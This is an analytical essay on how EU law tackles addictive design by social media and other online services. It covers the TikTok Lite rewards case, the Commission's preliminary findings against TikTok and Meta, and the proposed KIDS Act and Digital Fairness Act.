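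### TikTok Lite and the euro a day

In April 2024 TikTok launched a second app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users collected points for watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day, according to the European Commission's case summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024). They could exchange the points for Amazon or PayPal gift cards, or for virtual coins to spend on gifts for creators.

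Users could earn rewards for at most an hour of video a day, up to about one euro, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*. Up to €30 or so a month means little to most adults but is useful pocket money for a 14-year-old. TikTok said it limited the rewards to adults, who had to verify their age. The Commission suspected that TikTok had no effective age verification, so it treated the programme as a particular risk to children.

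Very large platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for this assessment and gave it one day to reply. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the European Commission (2024) opened proceedings, set new deadlines backed by possible fines, and said it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU as an interim measure. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension.

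On that day TikTok announced that it would suspend the programme itself, initially for 60 days. It also paused the launch of TikTok Lite in other member states, according to a statement by the European Commission (2024).

In July 2024 TikTok offered to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case. The case was the first the Commission closed under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

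TikTok did not admit a breach. It argued that it had not needed a full assessment because its preliminary analysis had concluded that the rewards should not have a critical impact on systemic risks. This points to a weakness in Article 34, because the company first decides whether a new feature is risky enough to require an assessment. A company that underestimates the risk may therefore skip the assessment that would have revealed its mistake.

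The Commission disagreed with TikTok. In its view, a feature that directly rewards regular use or longer sessions may have a critical impact, so TikTok must submit an assessment before launching one. This reasoning could extend beyond gift cards to a new streak feature, which would also reward a child for returning every day, so a very large platform would be wise to assess such a feature before launch.

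The Commission also concluded that additional safeguards could not have made the programme acceptable, because the rewards were inherently risky. It considered withdrawal proportionate partly because TikTok had not offered a milder solution that would work as well. That argument makes sense when a company volunteers the remedy, but would be less persuasive if the Commission imposed it over the company's objections.

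The TikTok Lite case is a poor guide to how the larger cases will end. The rewards programme was only weeks old, and TikTok could drop it without changing its main app. The missing risk assessment was also unusually easy to prove. Infinite scroll and personalised recommendations are central to the main app, so TikTok has much more reason to defend them.

### TikTok's main app

The Commission opened its first proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings on addictive design until 6 February 2026. The features it named were infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system.

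The Commission thought TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly "rewarding" users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. The Commission also thought TikTok had disregarded possible signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

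The Commission's claim about autopilot mode goes further than most of the research on individual features can support. Its claim that TikTok ignored usage data is easier to check. If a 14-year-old opens the app 60 times a day and is still watching at 1 a.m., TikTok can see this in its records. The Commission can compare those records with the risk assessment to see whether the company took them into account.

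The Commission was less careful when it presented the case to journalists. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that TikTok had 170 million users in the EU and that most of them were children. This cannot be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. Regnier also said that TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. The 7% figure is more informative because it identifies a group of heavy users, whereas the after-midnight ranking may partly reflect TikTok's general popularity.

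TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls, but the Commission doubted that they worked. The screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. For example, a teenager could close a midnight reminder with one tap and keep watching. Parental controls required time and skill from parents, so they may give the least protection to children whose parents are busy or unfamiliar with the app.

TikTok could respond with data on how many teenagers stop watching when a reminder appears. The Commission had access to internal data and may already have considered such figures, but outsiders could not check. Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt pointed out in *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission had still not published the findings themselves by early March.

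The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system. "Over time" could mean either phasing out infinite scroll or stopping it after someone has been scrolling for a while, and the second would be much easier for TikTok to accept.

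TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them through every means available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent. Stokel-Walker notes that ByteDance reportedly hoped for $186 billion in turnover in 2025. At that turnover, the maximum fine would be about $11.2 billion. The actual maximum may differ, because $186 billion was a target and the Commission would use turnover from the financial year before its decision. The largest DSA fine so far, against AliExpress, was €550 million.

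#### From time spent to content seen

The Commission issued two more sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in July, concerned the protection of minors, including children's accounts that were open to adults. The second, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed repeatedly recommends similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

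Limiting screen time would not solve this problem, because a teenager who watches for only 30 minutes a day could still see mostly videos about extreme dieting. Lisa Dittmer, a researcher at Amnesty International, says the findings closely match two of the organisation's studies. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes how the feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

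*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission thought the company had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. This may make the case easier to prove, since TikTok can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen risks it had already identified.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, and make user controls more accessible. It considered existing measures, such as the "not interested" button, ineffective. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

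Stopping the recommender system from using viewing time could affect TikTok more than adding screen-time breaks. A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects the findings to matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

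### Instagram and Facebook

On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over the same four features on Instagram and Facebook, in proceedings it had opened on 16 May 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night and had failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels (short videos) and stories (posts that normally disappear after a day) could lead to excessive use.

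The point about formats adds to the TikTok case, because an assessment that considered each format separately could miss the total time a child spends on Instagram. A 13-year-old who spends 40 minutes on reels, 30 on stories and 30 on the main feed has spent an hour and 40 minutes on the app, even if no single figure looks alarming.

Meta had turned on some time management tools by default for teenagers, but the Commission found them inadequate because teenagers could easily dismiss them. Parental controls worked only if parents had enough technical knowledge and were willing to spend time learning to use them. Meta also offered tips and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page, but the Commission did not think these reduced the risk enough. A child who finds it hard to stop scrolling may be unlikely to leave the feed to look for that page.

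The Commission suggested that Meta disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Users could presumably turn autoplay and infinite scroll back on, so changing the default is a milder remedy than removing them. The change might not achieve much if Instagram then prominently prompted every teenager to restore infinite scroll.

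The Article 28 guidelines already recommend turning off autoplay by default for minors. The Commission's suggestion in the Meta case is more ambitious because it is not limited to minors. It may also be easier to carry out, since Meta wouldn't need to know a user's age to apply the new setting.

Meta could argue in its reply that Article 35 requires effective measures but doesn't specify which ones, and propose stronger reminders while keeping infinite scroll. It would then need evidence that the reminders worked. Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $12 billion, which implies annual turnover of about $200 billion.

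Both cases appear to have remained open in early December 2026, with no final decision or binding commitments on addictive design. In July, the Commission was also still investigating possible rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

### Why the Commission did not use Article 25

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the DSA neither explicitly prohibits nor defines addictive design. Infinite scroll would have been difficult to challenge under Article 25, because it involves no false statement and users make no obvious decision to continue. TikTok and Meta could also have relied on the article's exception for practices already covered by consumer law.

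Articles 34 and 35 avoid both problems and let the Commission consider the combined effect of several features. A notification may bring a child back to the app, the recommender system may pick an appealing video, and autoplay may start the next one. Together, the three could have a greater effect than a regulator would expect from examining each one separately.

The Commission could also have relied on Article 28 alone, but that article protects only minors, and the Commission wanted to address risks to vulnerable adults too. The press release on the TikTok findings did not name any articles, but Lievens and colleagues think the findings are linked to Article 28 as well as to Articles 34 and 35.

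#### What becomes easier to prove

Article 34 gives the Commission an easier task than someone suing for damages. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design and awarded $6 million (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A claimant in a negligence case normally has to show that the company's conduct harmed them, whereas the Commission can ask whether the company examined a foreseeable risk and responded adequately.

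In Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue that a regulator does not need a clinical diagnosis of addiction. They suggest looking for a loss of autonomy, such as people staying longer than they intended or finding it hard to stop. They think a platform should address this if it happens predictably to a meaningful share of users, even if only a few develop severe symptoms.

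One proposed test has two parts. A regulator would first look for "attention abuse", measured by time spent and by exposure to content, including how intense the content is and how users respond to it. The regulator would then ask whether this affected users' autonomy, health or participation in social life. An advantage of the test is that it does not treat long sessions as harmful in themselves.

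#### What remains hard to prove

Baranowska and Malgieri also acknowledge that Article 34 is harder to enforce because the DSA does not define well-being. For example, the DSA does not specify how much night-time use a platform should treat as a risk, or how effective a protective measure must be.

If 1,000 teenagers set themselves a limit of one hour a day and 700 regularly dismissed the reminder and kept watching, that would be good evidence that the reminder doesn't work for most of them. But they might have kept watching because they enjoyed the videos, not because of infinite scroll. To justify disabling infinite scroll, the Commission would want evidence that teenagers kept to their limits more often without it.

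The Commission should therefore find it easier to show that an assessment was inadequate than that a company must remove a particular feature. If Meta ignored data on minors' use at night, the Commission can probably prove this from documents. But if Meta considered the data and chose a different remedy, the Commission must explain why that remedy was not reasonable, proportionate and effective.

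#### Could companies have known what the law required?

Julian Morgan doubts that the Commission's approach would survive a court challenge. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Morgan argues that authorities can impose penalties only under rules clear enough for companies to foresee what they must do. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll. A company could have read the duty to reduce systemic risks without realising it had to turn autoplay off by default.

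The Commission could have clarified this through guidelines on reducing specific risks, which Article 35(3) allows it to issue, but it had issued none on addictive design. Morgan also cites the General Court's 2025 judgment on Amazon, which treated systemic risk as a broad risk to society and did not adopt measurable criteria. The judgment leaves the Commission room to treat addictive design as a systemic risk, but it gives companies little help in deciding what to change.

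This is a serious objection to a fine for failing to turn off one particular feature, but a less convincing one to the whole case. The DSA's recitals mention interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour, and Article 35 lists design changes among the possible measures. Companies could have foreseen that they needed to examine the risk, even if they could not have predicted which remedy the Commission would prefer.

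The companies also had some warning from the Article 28 guidelines of July 2025. But the guidelines are not binding and interpret a different article, so they are weaker support for changes that would affect adults. They also came more than a year after the Commission opened both cases, so they are of limited use in judging what the companies should have known before then.

### The wider record on minors

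The Commission has also opened cases about age checks, pornography and strangers' access to children's accounts. The table includes Shein because of the allegation of addictive design, although that case is not specifically about minors. Days are counted from the opening of proceedings.

| Service and subject | Authority and opening date | Main legal basis | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: addictive design | Commission, 19 February 2024 | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Preliminary findings on 6 February 2026, after 718 days |
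| TikTok: protection of minors' accounts | Commission, 19 February 2024 | DSA, mainly Article 28 | Preliminary findings in July 2026, after about 29 months |
| TikTok: rabbit holes | Commission, 19 February 2024 | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Preliminary findings on 6 November 2026, after 991 days |
| TikTok Lite: rewards | Commission, 22 April 2024 | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Binding commitments on 5 August 2024, after 105 days; no finding of breach |
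| Facebook and Instagram: children under 13 | Commission, 16 May 2024 | DSA, Articles 28, 34 and 35 at opening | Preliminary findings on 29 April 2026, after 713 days |
| Facebook and Instagram: addictive design | Commission, 16 May 2024 | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Preliminary findings on 10 July 2026, after 785 days |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos: access by minors | Commission, May 2025 | DSA, Articles 28, 34 and 35 | No fine so far |
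| Roblox: violent content and harmful contacts | Dutch consumer authority, January 2026 | DSA, Article 28 | Investigation expected to take about a year |
| Shein: addictive design, among other issues | Commission, February 2026 | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 for addictive design | No fine so far |
| Snapchat: risks to minors, including vape sales | Commission, March 2026 | DSA, including Article 28 | No fine so far |

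None of these cases had led to a fine by early December. The two Meta investigations cover separate but connected issues. If Meta cannot keep children under 13 off Instagram, any addictive features on the app also affect them. Better age checks would protect some of these children, but would not change the feed for a 14-year-old with a legitimate account.

By March 2026, politicians in at least twelve countries, including France, Germany and Spain, supported national restrictions on children's access to social media, according to Lievens and colleagues. Many proposed a minimum age of 15 or 16.

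The DSA harmonises the rules across the EU, which limits how member states can restrict children's access to social networks. They should not add their own requirements on matters the DSA already covers. The Commission's position was that a country could set a minimum age but could not impose additional obligations on platforms. The French Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, similarly advised that banning children under 15 from using social networks would not breach EU law, but that imposing the ban on the platforms could cause difficulties.

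Platforms would then apply the national age limit as part of their existing duties under the DSA. This is slightly awkward, because the DSA is supposed to protect minors in the same way throughout the EU. A 15-year-old might be allowed to use Instagram in one country but not in a neighbouring one. The Commission and the national coordinators would also still do much of the enforcement, so a new age limit would not by itself make it faster.

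### Is enforcement too slow?

The Commission took much longer to reach preliminary findings in the addictive design cases than in the cases that ended in fines. It took 718 days for TikTok and 785 for Meta, compared with 207 for X, 270 for Temu and 461 for AliExpress.

A final decision could take many more months, and court challenges could add years. The Commission fined Temu about 10 months after issuing preliminary findings, AliExpress after 13 months and X after 17 months. At a similar pace, it would decide the TikTok addictive design case between December 2026 and July 2027, and the Meta case between May and December 2027. A child who was 13 when the Commission opened the TikTok case would be at least 16 by July 2027.

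Amnesty International called the February findings against TikTok "overdue but welcome". In Amnesty's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026), Dittmer urged the Commission to show it was willing and able to enforce the Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC also welcomed the findings, particularly the conclusion that TikTok's screen-time tools and parental controls were insufficient, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

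The Commission says it analysed the companies' risk assessments and internal data, sent several requests for information, reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. During this period it also worked on other parts of the TikTok investigation, issuing preliminary findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025 and accepting binding commitments on advertising transparency that December.

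This reasonably explains some of the delay. The Commission is trying to show how a personalised feed affects millions of people, which is harder than showing that X called unverified accounts "verified". If it acted too quickly and a court annulled the decision, children might wait longer for a change. But the companies' data on night-time use should have been available early in the investigation, and the public record does not make clear why assessing it took two years.

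The DSA also allows faster action through interim measures, and the threat of them helped end the TikTok Lite rewards within days. The Commission could make that threat because TikTok had failed to supply a required assessment, which was strong initial evidence of a breach. Suspending infinite scroll would be harder to justify while the companies dispute whether their assessments were adequate. Interim measures are therefore more useful against a new feature than against one that people have used for years.

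Pressure from the United States is another possible obstacle. The US government openly opposed at least one DSA fine in September 2026, when the Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge. That case did not concern addictive design, and the Commission still issued its rabbit-hole findings against TikTok two months later. Showing that US pressure had delayed the cases about minors would take more direct evidence.

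#### A settlement or a court ruling?

Preliminary findings can have an effect before a case ends. Morgan sees those against Meta as an opening move in a negotiation, in which the company might offer to redesign Instagram and Facebook to avoid years of litigation. The Commission would then get changes sooner, without having to prove that Articles 34 and 35 allow it to demand them.

The Commission's record makes a settlement plausible. TikTok withdrew its Lite rewards, and Meta agreed to simplify its tools for reporting illegal content, in both cases without a finding of breach. A settlement on infinite scroll would be harder to reach because it could reduce the time people spend on the apps and therefore advertising revenue. The companies might prefer to offer more screen-time reminders, which would cost them less.

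Such a settlement would help children only if the new measures worked better than those the Commission has already criticised. The settlement could, for example, require Meta to test the reminders and publish how often teenagers dismiss them. A weak settlement might be worse than waiting, because the Commission would have closed the case and other platforms would still not know what the law requires.

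Dittmer wants binding rules rather than minor changes to individual products. Morgan more modestly recommends guidelines under Article 35(3), developed with public consultation. These could explain which signs of compulsive use platforms should monitor and how they should test protective measures. The guidelines would not be binding and would take time to prepare, but the Commission could issue them without waiting for a new law. They would also make it harder for a company to argue in a later case that it could not have known what was expected.

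## What would the two laws proposed in autumn 2026 change for platforms?

Two proposals would write addictive design into binding EU law. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the term has not appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, would protect minors on certain services. The Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) and cover consumers of all ages. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still amend or reject both.

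### What the KIDS Act would ban

Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video-sharing companies to use any design that is "intended or likely" to lead minors into compulsive or excessive use. According to Galissaire, it names several such designs:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks;
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service;
- rewards for posting or livestreaming;
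- mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or risk losing benefits.

The last item closely matches how a streak works, since a child who misses one evening can lose a 46-day count. The DSA has no binding rule this specific.

The Article 28 guidelines warn against design "aimed predominantly at engagement", which lets a company argue about its motives. Under Article 9, which uses the words "intended or likely", a company could be in breach even if it had built its streak to help friends stay in touch. The authority would still need evidence that the streak was likely to encourage compulsive use, unless courts decide that a named feature is enough by itself. The Netflix experiment shows that adults watch for longer with autoplay, but longer viewing isn't always excessive.

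The KIDS Act also has design rules on recommender systems, default settings, contact with other users, spending and tools for guardians. Some of these rules apply to online games and app stores, and Article 14 covers chatbots. The proposal does not cover messaging services. Stephan Dreyer, a media law researcher, finds this notable because many of the risks from unwanted contact arise on those services (Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*).

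A company would have to apply the design rules to every user unless age assurance had shown that the user was an adult. This would reverse the awkward incentive in the DSA's ban on profiled advertising, under which a platform has fewer obligations if it knows little about its users' ages.

#### Age limits

Children under 13 could not have their own accounts, although a parent could give them limited access to video services made for young children. Parents could set up a restricted "mini account" for a 13- or 14-year-old, with a one-hour daily limit that parents could shorten but not extend. From 15, teenagers could open an account alone, and the design rules would protect them until they turned 18.

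These limits apply to services with certain risky features, such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers or recommendations based on profiling. Dreyer notes that every large platform today has at least one of these features, and that small and new services are not exempt. The limits cover only accounts, so a 12-year-old could still watch YouTube without logging in, though the general design rules would apply.

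#### Who would enforce it

Existing authorities would enforce most of the KIDS Act. The DSA's enforcers would supervise social media, video-sharing services, gaming platforms and app stores, so the Commission could act against TikTok or Instagram, and a national coordinator could act against a smaller network. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise chatbots. Member states would have to choose an authority for video games that are not platforms, and data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data.

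One company could easily have several supervisors. For example, the Commission might examine a social network's feed, an AI Act authority its chatbot and a data protection authority its age checks. Galissaire notes that Article 34(7) of the proposal calls for these supervisors to coordinate.

### Why the Digital Fairness Act is a regulation

The UCPD is a directive, so each member state had to write it into national law. The Digital Fairness Act would keep most of its substance but apply directly throughout the EU. The official reason is to make the rules more uniform, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives enforcement as the more important one. The Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

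It could do so in cases of "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities define these as practices likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, which together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities handle a coordinated case, the maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

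The difference can be large. Suppose a game company has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, of which €100 million comes from the countries where it used a false countdown. National law would have to set a maximum fine of at least €4 million, while the Commission could impose up to €60 million. Actual fines may be much lower.

Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so the authority would not have to show separately that the company had fallen short of professional diligence. The regulation would also cover selling in shops and on doorsteps, which is why Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call its title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

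### The new ban on dark patterns and Article 25

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act borrows much of its wording from Article 25 of the DSA, but with some important changes:

| Element | DSA, Article 25(1) | Digital Fairness Act, Article 10(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Online platforms, except small firms | Every trader with an online interface |
| Conduct | Designing, organising or operating the interface | The same |
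| Who benefits | Any user, including a business | Consumers |
| Deception and manipulation | The interface "deceives or manipulates" | The interface is "likely to deceive or manipulate" |
| Other effects | Materially distorts or impairs users' ability to make free and informed decisions | Likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour |

The biggest change would be in who must comply. Article 25 does not cover a misleading countdown in a single-player game, or a buried "delete account" button on a platform with 30 staff. Article 10 would cover both if they affected consumers in the way it describes.

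The words "likely to" should make the ban easier to enforce, because a company could hardly demand proof that particular users had misunderstood a button. The practical effect may be modest, since the Commission already fined X without testing the checkmark on anyone.

The change in the last row would narrow the ban. Article 25 protects decisions of any kind, including whether to report a post or trust an account, whereas Article 10 refers to economic behaviour. A child who gives up on reporting a bully is not obviously making an economic decision. The proposal partly makes up for this by stating in Article 3(3) that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. The Commission already takes this view of scrolling, but in non-binding guidance, and the proposal would make it law.

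Article 10 also keeps the troublesome word "otherwise", so it would remain open to argument whether a trivial deception breaches the ban.

A blacklist of ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances would settle some cases without that argument. The list includes fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Article 25(3) of the DSA mentions a practice similar to the second, but only as a possible subject for guidelines. If a game kept asking a child to turn notifications back on, an authority could point to the list instead of proving that the requests had impaired the child's choice.

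#### What would happen to the exception

Article 25(2) of the DSA excludes practices covered by the UCPD from the DSA's ban on dark patterns. The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the UCPD, but when the EU replaces a law, references to the old one normally carry over to the new one. If they do here, the exclusion would remain and probably cover more practices, because the Digital Fairness Act has its own ban on dark patterns.

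On the wide reading, Article 25 would still not apply when a trader deals with consumers. On the narrow reading, it would not apply to practices the new law prohibits, and Article 10 of that law prohibits almost the same practices as Article 25. Either way, Article 25 would mainly protect business users and people making non-economic decisions. The separate exception for practices covered by the GDPR would remain.

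At present, moving a case from the DSA to consumer law takes it away from the Commission and can lower the maximum fine. The move would matter less under the proposal, because the Commission could handle a sufficiently widespread consumer case itself, with the same 6% limit on fines as under the DSA. Amending Article 25(2) would still be better than leaving courts to decide which law applies.

### Addictive features and loot boxes

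Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Its main requirement is an off switch, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines the new digital rules, including interface design, so a company that hid the switch under several menus would risk breaching both articles.

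Other provisions deal with spending in games. Article 14 of the Digital Fairness Act would require a trader that sells items for a paid virtual currency to show the items' value in real money. If a product is aimed at minors or the trader knows that minors use it, virtual currencies would be off by default for minors, and only a parent could approve turning them on.

Article 14 would also affect loot boxes that a game sells for virtual currency. A 14-year-old could not buy one for 800 gems until a parent had approved the use of gems. Article 14 alone would not stop a game from selling the same box directly for euros. The Article 28 guidelines advise against paid loot boxes for minors, but they don't cover games outside the DSA.

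Showing the value in euros may not solve the whole problem. If a game sells gems only in packs of 500 for €4.99, the label on an 800-gem item could show about €7.98, although a child with no gems would have to buy two packs for €9.98.

### Autoplay on a 16-year-old's account

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a free video-sharing app with 60 million monthly users in the EU. Autoplay is on by default, and the user can turn it off in the settings.

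Today, no binding rule specifically requires the company to turn autoplay off. The Article 28 guidelines say it should be off by default for minors, but the company could try to show that other measures protect them equally well. Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission could argue, as it did in its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, that the company had not assessed the risk or responded adequately. Article 25 and consumer law are less certain grounds for a case, because courts may not accept that continuing to watch is the kind of decision those laws protect.

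The KIDS Act would be much more direct. At 16, the teenager could have an account without a parent's permission but would still be protected by Article 9, which names autoplay. The company would have to treat the user as a minor unless age assurance showed otherwise, and a risk assessment alone would not be a defence. It might keep autoplay but add a pause every 20 minutes, and the two sides could then argue over whether the pause was a "meaningful" break. Article 9 would apply even if the app had only 20 million users, whereas Articles 34 and 35 would not.

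Under the Digital Fairness Act, the 16-year-old would at least be able to switch autoplay off, including on a subscription service such as Netflix, which shows its own catalogue and so is neither an online platform under the DSA nor a video-sharing service. An authority could also argue that a particular form of autoplay manipulates consumers and breaches Article 10, whether or not users can switch it off.

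If both proposals became law, the KIDS Act would largely determine what the app could do until the user turned 18. After that, the company could turn on autoplay without breaks, and the user would have to find the setting to turn it off.

### Do switches leave the work to users?

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks Article 17 repeats the mistake of cookie banners. Companies would offer confusing controls, people would get frustrated, and industry would then blame the law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner.

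The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action and people chose whether to respond.

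One objection to these restrictions is that many adults like autoplay and can decide for themselves, although most people leave default settings alone. The Commission has a better answer for children than for adults, because the KIDS Act would restrict these features without waiting for a child to object. That answer depends on both laws passing.

The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Meta. In July 2026 it suggested that Instagram and Facebook should disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, without limiting this to minors. Four months later it proposed a law that would generally let companies leave such features on for adults. The two positions are legally compatible because a very large platform can have stricter duties than other traders, but Meta could cite the proposal as evidence that an off switch is a reasonable remedy.

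### Are the definitions clear enough?

Sibony and colleagues welcome several clarifications in the Digital Fairness Act, such as the rule on continued use and its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. They also think parts of the text need clarification or substantive improvement, including how its articles relate to each other. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be illegal as manipulation, and wants the law to prevent companies from using the switch as a defence.

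The KIDS Act's reference to "excessive" use is similarly unclear. Two hours of football videos on a Sunday may be harmless, while 40 minutes at 2 a.m. on a school night may not be. A company can't tell from the word alone which of these its design must prevent.

The law has to be somewhat vague, or companies could avoid it by slightly changing a button. The blacklist helps because it combines a general ban with specific ones, and the Commission could update it by delegated act, without a full new law. Sibony and colleagues would extend this power to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. But under the EU treaties, only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of a law, so a company could challenge a major addition. For addictive design, published examples of acceptable breaks and notifications would probably help developers more than a longer definition.

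### Does one feature need several laws?

Autoplay could come under the DSA, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act at once. Before the Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing law already dealt with the harms (European Policy Centre, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*). After publication, three retail associations called for effective enforcement, a focus on genuine gaps and no unnecessary burdens on companies that already comply (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

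They have a point about deception, because the UCPD already prohibits many dark patterns. Weak enforcement may explain why these persist better than a lack of rules does. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers dark patterns but replies that they have spread anyway, partly because authorities must carry out a complex assessment each time. A blacklist and stronger powers for the Commission would address that problem.

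The case for new rules is stronger for addictive design, because the existing duties are vague or apply only to the largest platforms. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. Games and streaming services can have the same incentives as social networks, so a law limited to platforms would miss some of these designs.

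The overlap could still lead to parallel investigations of the same feature. EU law limits double punishment, but the Court of Justice has accepted separate proceedings under different laws if the rules are clear and the authorities coordinate. The two proposals would be easier to defend if they specified which authority should act first. The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, but this figure includes the value of lost time, which is hard to measure.

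### Would everyone have to prove their age?

To keep out children under 15, platforms would also have to establish that their other users are at least 15. Dreyer explains that they would have six months after the KIDS Act began to apply to find out whether existing account holders were under 15, and would then have to deactivate accounts whose holders' age they could not establish.

A platform could skip the age check if it was highly certain that the account holder was over 15, for example because of when they opened the account or because they had stored credit card details. A card is imperfect evidence, since it may belong to a parent.

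This exemption is also limited to the minimum age of 15, while the design rules apply until the user is 18. A 40-year-old with a long-standing account might keep it without an age check but still have to prove they are an adult to get autoplay without breaks.

The Commission's age verification app could reduce how much privacy adults lose, but it is less useful for the new limit of 15 because it can prove lower ages only in some countries. Parents who set up mini accounts would face another check. Henrik Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish digital rights site Femte juli, objects to extensive verification of guardians and fears the law would make small private game servers very hard to run (Alexandersson (2026), in *Nu avgörs EU:s åldersgränser för sociala medier*).

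The objection is strongest against the age limits, which cannot work without age checks, and weaker against the design rules, because a company could give everyone the protected version and ask for proof of age only from adults who wanted a different one. Parliament and the Council could therefore keep Article 9 even if they weakened or dropped the age limit of 15.

### Where the proposals stand

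Both proposals were at an early stage in December 2026. Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee leads on the KIDS Act. The civil liberties committee will only give an opinion, which Alexandersson criticises because of the Act's effects on privacy. As of 3 November, Parliament had not appointed a rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the committee, and had recorded no amendments or votes. A Council working party was discussing the text and was due to meet again on 2 December. The public could comment until 26 November, and the Commission will send Parliament and the Council a summary of the comments, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

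The minimum age is likely to be disputed. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, Parliament called for a limit of 16, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). A 15-year-old could therefore open an account alone under the Commission's proposal but would need a parent's consent under Parliament's. Parliament has not yet decided its position on the bill.

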